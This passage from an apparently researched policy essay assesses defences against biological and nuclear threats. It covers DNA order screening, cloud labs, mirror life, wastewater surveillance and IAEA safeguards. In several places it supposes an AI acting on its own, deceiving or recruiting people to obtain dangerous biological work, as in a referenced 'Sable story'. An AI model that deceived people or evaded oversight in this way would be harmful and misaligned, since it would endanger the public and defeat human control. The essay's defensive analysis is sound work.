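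Money is part of the reason so few suppliers visibly screen their orders. A supplier that screens pays for software and reviewers and may lose customers to cheaper or faster rivals, while everyone shares the safety benefit. IBBIS tries to lower the cost with its Common Mechanism, a free screening tool built with experts from four continents. IBBIS runs it from Switzerland so that it doesn't appear to serve any one government. SecureDNA, another Swiss-based non-profit, offers free screening that uses encryption to keep customers' orders private. An international standard for screening DNA orders, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024. It isn't binding by itself, but countries can refer to it in their own rules. Two of the four people who wrote the paper by Zakaria and colleagues have a stake in wider adoption, since one works for IBBIS and the other for SecureDNA, but others can fairly easily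 check the low count of suppliers that visibly screen.

Suppliers that screen orders may also do it badly. In one red-team study, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested, shipped material they should have stopped. Researchers have since begun to develop stronger checks. Another group found that screening software missed some AI-designed sequences, and major suppliers then updated their methods. A later test of updated software found that performance still varied between tools.

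These results are strong evidence against treating consortium membership as proof that a supplier would catch a dangerous order. They also make NIST's testing role the most useful part of the new American policy, since suppliers have largely vouched for themselves until now. The test of 38 suppliers came before that policy, so only repeating it will show whether verification has helped.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this area, set goals for 2030. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order about 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). That would be a high value for a single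 early step in the formula for timely detection.

A malicious customer wouldn't pick a supplier at random, however. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to keep such a customer from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. This goal partly conflicts with public measurement. Legislators need to know how poor coverage is before they will fix it, but publishing details of which suppliers fail would help malicious customers. The best compromise seems to be to test suppliers privately and publish only the totals.

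### Machines on the bench and laboratories in the cloud

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so no supplier can withhold the DNA before it arrives. One answer is to build screening into the machine. Under the new American policy, newly sold synthesizers must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, and any limited offline use must meet conditions that NIST has verified. The EU proposal would also require these machines to include screening, and the British guidance covers them but is voluntary.

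Machines that laboratories already own are a harder problem. 王 reports that the American policy applies only to new ones. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require them to. The gap should shrink as old machines wear out, though nobody can yet say how quickly. The sale of a machine is only a weak sign, because the buyer may use it for years and the seller learns little about what it is used for.

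Cloud laboratory operators see a great deal of what their customers are doing, since customers have to submit instructions detailed enough for machines to follow. They can also stop an experiment at once, much as a DNA supplier can hold an order. But the rules for this business are much less developed. The duties that NTI lists in the new American policy cover the buying, selling and screening of DNA, RNA and synthesizers, but not running experiments for other people.

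Proposed safeguards for cloud laboratories mostly copy those used by DNA suppliers. Operators would verify customers, have a person review risky experiments before they run, and keep logs for investigators. Some biosecurity specialists have suggested an industry consortium, like the IGSC, so that operators could agree on what to refuse. Contract laboratories with human staff could adopt the same measures, and their staff may also notice nonsensical requests that an automated system might miss.

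Laboratories have more difficulty knowing their customer when an AI agent places the order, because the agent may have an account and a payment card without anyone at the laboratory knowing who is responsible for it. Zakaria and colleagues describe a "Know Your Scientist" model, based on the principles of anti-money-laundering rules, which focuses more on verifying the user than on inspecting each request. If cloud laboratories applied it, an agent could order experiments only on behalf of an identified person who answers for them. This would also help guard against an AI acting on its own, which would have to deceive or recruit somebody first. The AI in the Sable story does recruit people, so the requirement would add a step without ruling this out.

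An operator may still see only a small part of a project, and that part can look exactly the same whether the project is dangerous or ordinary.

### Mirror life: a warning of at least ten years

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins using only "left-handed" amino acids, and its DNA and RNA using only "right-handed" sugars. *Mirror life* would be an organism built from the opposite forms. No such organism is known to exist, so scientists would have no natural example to copy and would have to build all the essential machinery of a living cell in mirror-image form.

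In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published "Confronting risks of mirror life" in *Science*. They judged that creating mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. But they concluded that such bacteria might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape. The predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control mirror bacteria either. If mirror bacteria escaped and spread, there might be no way to remove them from the environment.

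Several of the authors had initially doubted the danger, and Adamala stopped her own attempt to build a mirror cell. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They didn't ask for a ban on all mirror-image chemistry, parts of which may lead to useful medicines. A technical report of about 300 pages gave the detailed reasoning so that other scientists could look for mistakes. Researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risks and possible limits.

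The largest change since then came in July 2026, when the White House issued a new policy on high-risk life-science research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the policy names mirror life among seven kinds of work the federal government will not fund. Researchers who break the policy can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for five years. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, defended the policy by arguing that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

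That rule covers only funding, and controls on privately funded research in the United States would need an act of Congress. The American government took about 19 months after the published warning to refuse to fund such work. In September 2026, nearly two years after the warning, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it. That pace is tolerable for a threat a decade away, but it would be far too slow for one six months away.

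Restraint also lengthened the warning, because the 2024 estimate assumed large investments and the work takes longer if the money doesn't come. This is unusual in this field, where defenders can normally only try to measure how much time they have. Restraint worked because the people who understood the technology best were few, worked mostly in the open and didn't want the outcome they were warning about.

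A covert programme would have none of those features. It could also benefit from related research that continues for good reasons, so the time it needs may fall even while the open field holds back. The estimate of at least a decade was a judgement about the technology of 2024. AI has progressed rapidly in the two years since, so somebody ought to repeat the estimate regularly. A laboratory assembling more and more of the parts of a mirror cell would be a fairly clear early sign, because there are few innocent reasons to assemble all of them.

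### Work that never places an outside order

Suppliers only have information from their customers, so they would not notice an institution that already has the pathogen, equipment and staff and may not need to buy anything.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the sender worked in a laboratory authorised to hold anthrax and there was no DNA order for suppliers to examine, so only colleagues and supervisors could have noticed anything.

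Governments can hide much larger projects. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions for years but began to learn the programme's scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Satellite pictures of the buildings proved little, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look much the same from outside. Mehta and Hopkins note that American intelligence agencies now state outright that offensive biological weapons programmes exist, and a state that runs one can make its own DNA.

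In universities and research institutes, institutional oversight takes the place of a supplier's review. The July 2026 White House policy makes researchers and universities responsible for identifying work that could cause serious harm, and sends proposals that may involve dangerous changes to pathogens to an independent review board. This can catch a well-meaning scientist who has underestimated a risk, but does little about one who lies on the form. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

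In the AI scenarios, the value of screening therefore depends on who helps the AI. An AI working through an isolated amateur would probably have to buy materials, and a supplier that screens well could stop the project there. An AI that had won over a government or the head of a well-equipped institute might never need to order from an independent supplier. Better screening would remove many of the easier routes but leave those that require powerful accomplices. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, supports screening but calls it only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against an outbreak from any source.

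## How soon after release would disease surveillance notice?

DNA suppliers and laboratory staff can stop a pathogen only before its release. After that, the remaining slow step is its spread. A contagious pathogen has to multiply inside each person before it can infect the next, which takes time however well planned the release is.

Early in an outbreak, total infections double at a fairly steady rate. If an outbreak starts with one infection and doubles every D days, the time until N people have caught the disease is

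t = D × log₂(N)

For a city of one million people, the formula gives these dates:

| People who have caught it | Share of the city | If infections double every 5 days | If infections double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Day 33 | Day 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Day 50 | Day 30 |
| 10,000 | 1% | Day 66 | Day 40 |
| 100,000 | 10% | Day 83 | Day 50 |

Real outbreaks grow less steadily than this. The first few infections may die out or take off by chance, and growth slows later as people become immune or avoid each other. An outbreak that began with 100 infections would start 33 days into the slower column.

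A tenfold rise in infections takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). If infections double every 5 days, that is about 17 days, so a surveillance system that is ten times more sensitive can detect the outbreak about 17 days sooner. If infections double every 3 days, the same improvement gains only about 10 days.

### Four ways to notice an outbreak

The oldest method relies on doctors to report unusual cases. A doctor who sees several patients with severe pneumonia and no obvious cause may call the local health department. This can catch a new disease, but only after people have fallen ill, sought care and been recognized as unusual cases. If the disease looks like flu, many patients may visit clinics before anyone suspects anything else.

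Routine laboratory tests are quick, but laboratories mostly test for a fixed list of known pathogens, so a patient with a new virus tests negative for flu and COVID-19. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) work with commercial laboratories to pool and sequence these negative samples, for about $26 million.

Wastewater testing can detect infections in people who never see a doctor, because many viruses end up in sewage. One sample can represent hundreds of thousands of people. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) reports that wastewater tests in Houston picked up measles before doctors had reported any cases. In 2013, Israeli officials found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat and started a mass vaccination campaign before any child was paralysed. They already had a test and a vaccine for polio,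 but would have had neither for a new virus. Most programmes use PCR, a sensitive method that copies and detects a chosen stretch of genetic material, so someone must design a test for a virus before they can find it.

*Metagenomic surveillance* means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, to find pathogens nobody was looking for. Adalja and colleagues say results typically take several days or longer. The method also costs more than PCR and can pick up human DNA, which raises privacy concerns.

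| Route | Can it find an unknown pathogen? | Does somebody have to fall ill first? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Yes | Yes | Early cases look ordinary |
| Routine laboratory tests | Rarely | Usually | Fixed list of targets |
| Wastewater PCR | No | No | Fixed list of targets |
| Metagenomic surveillance | Yes | No | Cost, turnaround and hard-to-read results |

### How many people catch a virus before sequencing finds it?

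The most detailed estimate comes from a team at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now the detection arm of SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit. Sewage contains so much genetic material from bacteria and other sources that a sequencing machine may read millions of fragments before it reaches one from the virus of interest. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, estimates how rare the viral fragments are. The team matched 481 samples from four earlier studies in California, Ohio and Copenhagen with local infection estimates for 11 viruses, then fitted a statistical model.

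When 1 percent of people caught the COVID-19 virus in a week, the virus made up between about one in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion of the sequenced fragments, depending on the study. Grimm and colleagues counted a virus as detected once sequencing had found 100 of its fragments, and calculated how much weekly sequencing at a single site would cost per year.

| Type of virus and method | Yearly cost to find it before 1% of people have caught it | Yearly cost to find it before 0.01% have |
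|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, with enrichment | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it spreads through faeces. Detecting a respiratory virus at an infection level of 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent gives 33 more days of warning if infections double every 5 days. This would cost an extra $1.8 million a year at each site based on data from the study with the best results, or $7.6 million based on the next best.

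Enrichment makes the early alarm far cheaper. It uses molecular probes to pull out genetic material from chosen viruses, in this case the roughly 40 respiratory viruses on a commercial panel. However, a panel may make the system less sensitive to anything unexpected, and detecting the unexpected is the main reason to sequence everything. The lower costs in the bottom row therefore apply to a virus that is already on the panel.

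Grimm and colleagues attribute much of the huge range within each row to differences in sewers and laboratory methods, which is partly good news because laboratories can copy the methods that work best. But only three of the four studies provided data on the COVID-19 virus, and influenza A didn't appear in any of the untargeted samples. Few people in California had flu when researchers took the samples there, because of the pandemic. An earlier British study, *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, also found untargeted sequencing too insensitive for tracking viruses in detail.

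Some newer prices are much lower. Adalja and colleagues report that a state-funded programme in Houston can run metagenomic tests on wastewater for as little as $500 a sample. Two samples a week would cost $52,000 a year per site, or $52 million for 1,000 sites. But the price per sample doesn't indicate how rare a virus can be before the test misses it, so the $52,000 isn't comparable with the $2 million needed for very early detection.

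A nasal swab tests only one person, but a person with a respiratory virus carries a lot of it in the nose. IFP's plan to swab travellers at 20 American airports would cost $44 million and, in simulations, find a new respiratory virus before 0.015 percent of air travellers had caught it. Testing aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million and find a virus before 0.04 percent had. These are shares of travellers, and a disease released inside the United States might be well established before it showed up among people flying in.

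Turnaround can matter as much as sensitivity. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut its system's end-to-end turnaround from 14 days to 3. In the example city, a virus takes 17 days to go from infecting 1 percent of people to 10 percent. If a system detects the virus at 1 percent, a 14-day turnaround leaves less than 3 of those days, while a 3-day turnaround leaves nearly 14. If infections double every 3 days, cutting turnaround by 11 days gives slightly more warning than making the system ten times more sensitive.

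### Diseases that spread before they cause symptoms

Doctors see only people who are already ill. If symptoms appear L days after infection and infections double every D days, then about 2^(L/D) people have been infected for each person who has fallen ill. With a 5-day doubling time, that is two people if symptoms take 5 days to appear and 64 if they take 30. A doctor who needs ten ill patients to spot a pattern would see it after about 20 infections in the first case and 640 in the second, even if every patient came to the same clinic.

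Sequencing avoids this delay as long as people shed the virus before they feel ill. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues at RAND, 2026) simulated three ways of deciding when to sequence samples from a population resembling a deployed military force: waiting for people with symptoms, waiting for unusual readings from wearable sensors, and sampling the environment continuously. For a virus like the original strain of COVID-19, environmental sampling found the outbreak first and wearables came second. Both had less of an advantage over waiting for symptoms when the disease spread very easily, when few infected people went without symptoms, and when the latent period was short.

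HIV's worst effects come late, and the virus had already reached several continents when American doctors first described AIDS in 1981. RAND has studied a similar "silent" biological attack, which would infect much of a population before symptoms show. The virus in the Sable story would be even harder for doctors to notice, because its early symptoms look like a mild cold. In both cases, metagenomic surveillance would have a better chance of detecting the virus, if it reached the samples and somebody recognised its sequence as dangerous.

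### Surveillance programmes in late 2026

The United States built most of its wastewater network with emergency COVID-19 money, which is running out. The CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance between fiscal years 2020 and 2025. Adalja and colleagues report that this paid for about 1,500 sites covering roughly 45 percent of the population. Funding fell to $155 million in fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027.

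Congress may not accept that cut. In March 2026, senators from both parties introduced the PREDICT Act to expand wastewater monitoring, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised to help advance it (Washington Examiner, *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*, 2026). In early December, shortly after the United States lost its measles elimination status, a bipartisan group of lawmakers was again backing a wastewater bill (The Sumter Item, *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing*, 2026). But Congress will probably carry its budget talks into January (Ladyzhets, *Congress’ latest 2027 budget drafts mention Long COVID and ME*, 2026). The network was still running in October, when the CDC updated its national figures for flu, COVID-19 and RSV.

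Losing monitoring sites delays detection rather than preventing it, because a disease that starts in an unmonitored town eventually reaches a monitored one. If that takes two weeks and infections double every five days, about seven times as many people will have caught it by then.

Most American wastewater monitoring sites test only for known viruses. The main exception is CASPER, a network of university laboratories, SecureBio and other partners that sequences everything in its wastewater samples. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 CASPER samples from 27 sites over two years. SecureBio also collects nasal swabs in public places around Boston.

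The CDC collects swabs from volunteers and wastewater from aircraft at airports. In early 2025, CBS News' *How disease detectives are hunting for viruses at major U.S. airports* described testing aircraft wastewater at four airports for seven known viruses, with results within 48 hours. The testing had once found new COVID-19 variants three weeks before they appeared in city wastewater. The CDC budget request for 2027 supports a new programme called Biothreat Radar, which would include metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. IFP's proposals for travellers and clinical samples total $80 million, more than the $70 million requested for genomic surveillance.

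England ended its national COVID-19 wastewater programme in 2022. Britain's main metagenomic project, mSCAPE, uses data from hospital patients, so it can detect a disease only after people become ill enough to need care. A revised EU directive requires member states to set up wastewater monitoring for public health, and they have until July 2027 to put the directive into national law. Wastewater monitoring exists in both richer and poorer countries, but many programmes use PCR and so, like the American network, cannot detect new viruses.

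### Working out what a signal means

A strange sequence in sewage may come from a new virus, a farm, a research laboratory or contaminated equipment. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a false alarm in 2025. A contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein alongside apparently synthetic material and couldn't rule out something malicious. A report of the finding reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend, but it was full of jargon and didn't explain how the sample was collected. Experts needed several days to establish that the material was a contaminant introduced during sequencing.

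PCR results can mislead too. During the 2024 outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in American dairy cows, PCR tests suddenly detected H5 viruses in wastewater at several sites. Investigators eventually traced the signals to milk-processing plants and water used to wash farm vehicles.

More sensitive systems will probably produce more cases like these, because they pick up fainter traces of everything. If infections double every five days, a real outbreak will double in size while officials spend five days checking the alarm. Too many false alarms can also make officials slower to respond. BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for biological agents, lost the trust of state and local partners partly because of false positives. A second sample from the same sewer and a set of swabs from nearby hospitals would settle many cases, but only if officials have arranged in advance who collects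 them.

### What COVID-19 showed about detection and response

The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in the first half of December 2019. By the end of the month, about three weeks after the first known illness, doctors had noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, and private laboratories had used metagenomic sequencing to find a coronavirus related to SARS in patient samples.

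| Date | Event | Days since the Wuhan notice |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan health officials publicly report the pneumonia cluster | 0 |
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 |
| 20 January | China publicly confirms spread between people | 20 |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down | 23 |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization declares an international emergency | 30 |
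| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown | 69 |
| 23 March | Britain announces a national lockdown | 83 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the first fully tested vaccine | 337 |

An earlier alarm would have helped most in Wuhan. If infections were doubling every 5 days, a lockdown 17 days sooner would have come when about a tenth as many people were infected. It is much less clear that Britain or Italy would have acted 17 days sooner, because both had the virus's genome and could see what was happening in Wuhan, yet waited until their own hospitals were filling up.

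They also had trouble detecting the virus at home. The first confirmed American patient landed in Washington state on 15 January without knowing he was ill, and CBS News notes that officials still can't be sure he was the first case. Many countries mainly tested people who had recently been in China, so they missed most local spread. Italian researchers later found traces of the virus in sewage from Milan and Turin dated 18 December 2019, two months before Italy identified its first locally acquired case. The test they used didn't exist in December. At the time, only untargeted sequencing could have detected the virus, and it might well have missed such low levels.

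### What an earlier alarm would buy

Seventeen days is enough to confirm a finding and start handing out stockpiled masks and gowns, but making a vaccine takes much longer. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between publication of the genome and Britain's first authorisation of a vaccine.

Through the 100 Days Mission, governments and companies aim to have diagnostics, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). If COVID-19 vaccines had arrived 100 days after the virus's genome was published, they would have come on 20 April 2020, just after deaths in Britain's first wave had peaked but long before the second wave.

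The mission is well short of its goal. In January 2026 the Secretariat reported some progress but also uneven investment and a stagnating pipeline of new products. The Secretariat considers the 100-day target impossible in many regions, according to the news site Health Policy Watch. The Secretariat will operate only until March 2027, according to GloPID-R (2026), an international network of research funders.

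Even 100 days is too long if nothing slows the disease. If infections double every 5 days, they grow about a millionfold in 100 days, which is 20 doublings. Early detection is much more valuable if people can also slow the spread while they wait.

Suppose one system detects a virus in the example city at 100 infections and another at 10,000. Both need a week to report and confirm it, by which time total infections have reached about 260 and 26,000. If isolation, masks and distancing then lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, infections grow 32-fold in the 100 days before the vaccine arrives. About 8,400 people, fewer than 1 percent of the city, would have caught the disease by then with the early alarm, compared with about 840,000 with the late one, though growth would slow before reaching that number as fewer people remained to infect.

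That calculation assumes people already have what they need to slow the disease. In spring 2020 many hospitals ran short of masks and gowns, and manufacturers needed months to catch up. A stockpile made in advance removes that delay. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that American agencies want to raise spending on the national stockpile from $750 million in 2026 to $2.1 billion in 2027.

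## How early have covert nuclear and chemical programmes been found?

Metagenomic surveillance has never faced a deliberate release, so nobody knows how well it would detect one. Nuclear monitoring has a much longer record. The IAEA made its first field inspection in 1962, and several governments have since tried to build nuclear weapons in secret. They all needed buildings, equipment and years of work, so their cases are some of the best evidence on whether slow physical steps give useful warning.

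### The inspectors' deadlines

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and allow the IAEA to check their nuclear material. In these checks, known as *safeguards*, inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to compare a country's accounts with what is there. To plan them, the IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon its inspectors need to notice the loss.

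In its current glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. *Conversion time* is the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's estimate of it assumes that a country has already made all other preparations, including building the secret workshops, rehearsing the work and testing the non-nuclear parts, and it excludes transport and final assembly.

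| Class of material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Usable in a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor, and not yet used as fuel | About one to three weeks | One month |
| The same kind of material inside used reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Material that still needs enrichment or time in a reactor | Three to twelve months | One year |

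The goals come from the IAEA glossary of 2001, which allows longer intervals in countries where the agency is satisfied that nothing is hidden. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) explains that the one-year goal dates from a time when most enrichment plants were hard to switch to making weapons material, and that a goal set today would be much shorter. The IAEA has since moved towards a separate plan for each country, based on the routes that country could take to a weapon. It now defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on such a route, which is close to T in the formula for the detection window.

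The 2001 glossary also has targets for how reliably inspectors should notice missing material. Inspectors plan their sampling to give either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of detection, depending on the case, and usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less. If one check in a thousand involved a real diversion, a thousand checks with a 90 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would produce about 50 false alarms and at most one real alarm. Inspectors have to investigate every alarm before accusing anyone, and that investigation is part of the response time.

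### Is a month soon enough?

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's detection goals allow too much time by the agency's own estimates. For the most readily usable material, the IAEA estimates a conversion time of 7 to 10 days, which Cochran thought reasonable, but the detection goal is a month. A country could therefore finish the weapon parts before inspectors were due to detect anything. Cochran added that both periods are far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and too short even for IAEA staff to write a report for the agency's governing board and for the board to report to the UN Security Council. Cochran also noted that inspectors visit less often than the goals require, because the agency is short of money and some member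 countries resist.

Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and conversion takes 10 days. A country that starts the day after a visit finishes nearly three weeks before the next one. If it starts on a random day, there is a one-in-three chance that a visit falls within the conversion period, and such a visit leaves an average of five days to respond.

Rosenthal and colleagues don't address Cochran, but they come close to a reply when they argue that the IAEA's job is to sound the alarm and that enforcement belongs to the Security Council. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) describe wide disagreement about how much timeliness safeguards need, with many member countries putting more emphasis on assurance that nothing is missing than on deterring diversion through early detection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017) likewise reports that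 in practice the IAEA gives more weight to its quantity goals than to its timeliness goals.

None of this answers Cochran's objection that the Security Council would have no time to act. The assumptions behind conversion time provide a better answer. A country can convert material in ten days only if it has already built and tested nearly everything else, which usually takes years and leaves its own signs. The monthly inspection is a last check after many earlier chances to notice. But Cochran is right about a country that has completed its preparations unseen. T would then be about ten days and R would be months, so there would be no detection window.

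Iraq came closest to testing this. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash plan to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a weapon within months. Inspectors were visiting about twice a year, and on a routine visit that November they found the fuel still in place. The bombing of January 1991 interrupted the plan at an early stage.

Apart from such cases, countries have mostly not diverted declared material. Rosenthal and colleagues write that nobody has detected or reported a meaningful diversion. That may be because the risk of being caught deters governments, or because they think a secret plant is safer than stealing from a site monitored by cameras.

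### Five covert efforts

| Case | Work began | When outsiders knew | What gave it away | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | About 1982 | Suspicious purchases by 1990; true scale only in 1991 | A defector and inspections after the Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea, first reactor and related plants | About 1980 | Reactor seen in the early 1980s; false accounts found in 1992 | Satellite pictures, then inspectors' measurements | A freeze in 1994; first nuclear test in 2006 |
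| Iran, enrichment | Mid-1980s | Public from August 2002 | An exile group's announcement, then inspections | An agreement in 2015; air strikes in 2025 |
| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | Building noticed by 2005; purpose clear in spring 2007 | Photographs taken inside | Israel bombed it in September 2007 |
| A.Q. Khan's supply network | Sales to Iran from about 1987 | Partly known by about 2000; public in 2004 | Informants and an intercepted shipment | Libya gave up its programme; Khan confessed |

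The starting dates are approximate, and intelligence agencies sometimes knew more than they said. Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who took enrichment designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them in Pakistan's weapons programme, and later sold the technology to other governments.

Outsiders had clear knowledge of the programme about six years after work began in Syria, nine years after in Iraq and 17 years after in Iran. In all four countries, they found out before the government had tested a weapon. The slow steps gave outsiders time, but much of it passed before they understood what was happening.

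Analysts could seldom identify a covert programme from its buildings alone. American analysts had picked out the Syrian building in satellite pictures by 2005, but they couldn't tell what it was for because its builders had disguised it. Photographs from inside showed its purpose two years later. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes an extensive secret programme in Iraq, some of it near the research sites that the IAEA was inspecting.

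North Korea expelled inspectors in April 2009 and then fitted out a large enrichment hall inside an existing building at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Satellites had been photographing Yongbyon for almost three decades, but the outside world learned of the hall only in November 2010, when the North Koreans showed it to Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American scientist.

People usually exposed covert programmes by talking or by passing on a document or photograph. A long project employs many people and buys from many firms, so each extra year brings more chances of a leak. In these cases, much of the warning value of slow physical steps came from giving people more time to expose the project. A project that needed very few people would give less warning, even if its buildings took just as long to finish.

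Early human warnings could also fail to stop proliferation. A colleague in the Netherlands became suspicious of Khan in the mid-1970s, and Khan's employer moved him away from sensitive work. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could keep watching him. More than a decade after his return, Khan was selling what he had learned.

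### What governments did with the time

North Korea is the best example of an inspection system working as designed. In 1992, soon after inspections began, the IAEA found that its measurements didn't match what the country had declared. In 1993 it asked for a *special inspection*, a visit outside the normal routine to additional places, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it suspended its withdrawal on day 89 of the 90-day notice period. When it left in 2003, it said those 89 days counted and it needed to give only one more day's notice.

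Fourteen years passed between the discovery of North Korea's covert nuclear programme in 1992 and its first nuclear test, which is far more warning than a pandemic is likely to give. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would hit Seoul. It instead negotiated a freeze that lasted about eight years. If the quickest response is too dangerous, the defender has to rely on a slower one, such as an agreement that the other side can abandon at any time.

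Response time evidently depends far more on politics than on how quickly anyone can confirm a sign. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in an air strike about six months after obtaining the photographs of it. Israel acted alone, against one building that hadn't started operating, and Syria didn't retaliate. Diplomacy with Iran took 13 years from the public disclosure to the 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018.

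Monitoring can get worse after a response, as it did in Iran. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the campaign. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants then known to be operating, but they ended inspections at the bombed sites. Iran hasn't said what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

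Five months after the strikes, the IAEA was already calling a check on that uranium "long overdue" (Iran International, *IAEA urges Iran to restore full access to nuclear sites hit in June strikes*, 2025). Another war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and the IAEA's director general said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By 13 November the agency was urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

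The uranium had therefore gone unchecked for about 17 months, when the goal was one month. This isn't evidence that Iran has diverted it. The IAEA said in March that it believed a significant amount was still in the tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images can show activity at the entrances, but not how much uranium is inside. The strikes probably lengthened T in the formula by destroying plants that Iran would have to rebuild, but also lowered the chance that anyone would notice the remaining steps. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether Iran has another working plant, which outsiders don't know.

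### Programmes that never came to light

All five cases are in the table because somebody found them. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993. Other governments had suspected a programme, and a Soviet satellite had spotted what looked like a test site in 1977, but nobody outside the country had a full picture until South Africa's government provided it. Romania's case is smaller but more worrying. Its former government secretly produced a small amount of plutonium, and Rosenthal and colleagues note that the IAEA learned of this only because the next government reported it.

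The missing cases matter because the average delay among discovered programmes is almost no guide to how many escape. Suppose that every covert programme takes ten years and that watchers have a 10 percent chance of finding it in any one year. They would catch 65 percent of programmes before completion, after an average of 4.6 years. If the yearly chance were only 3 percent, they would catch 26 percent, after an average of 5.2 years.

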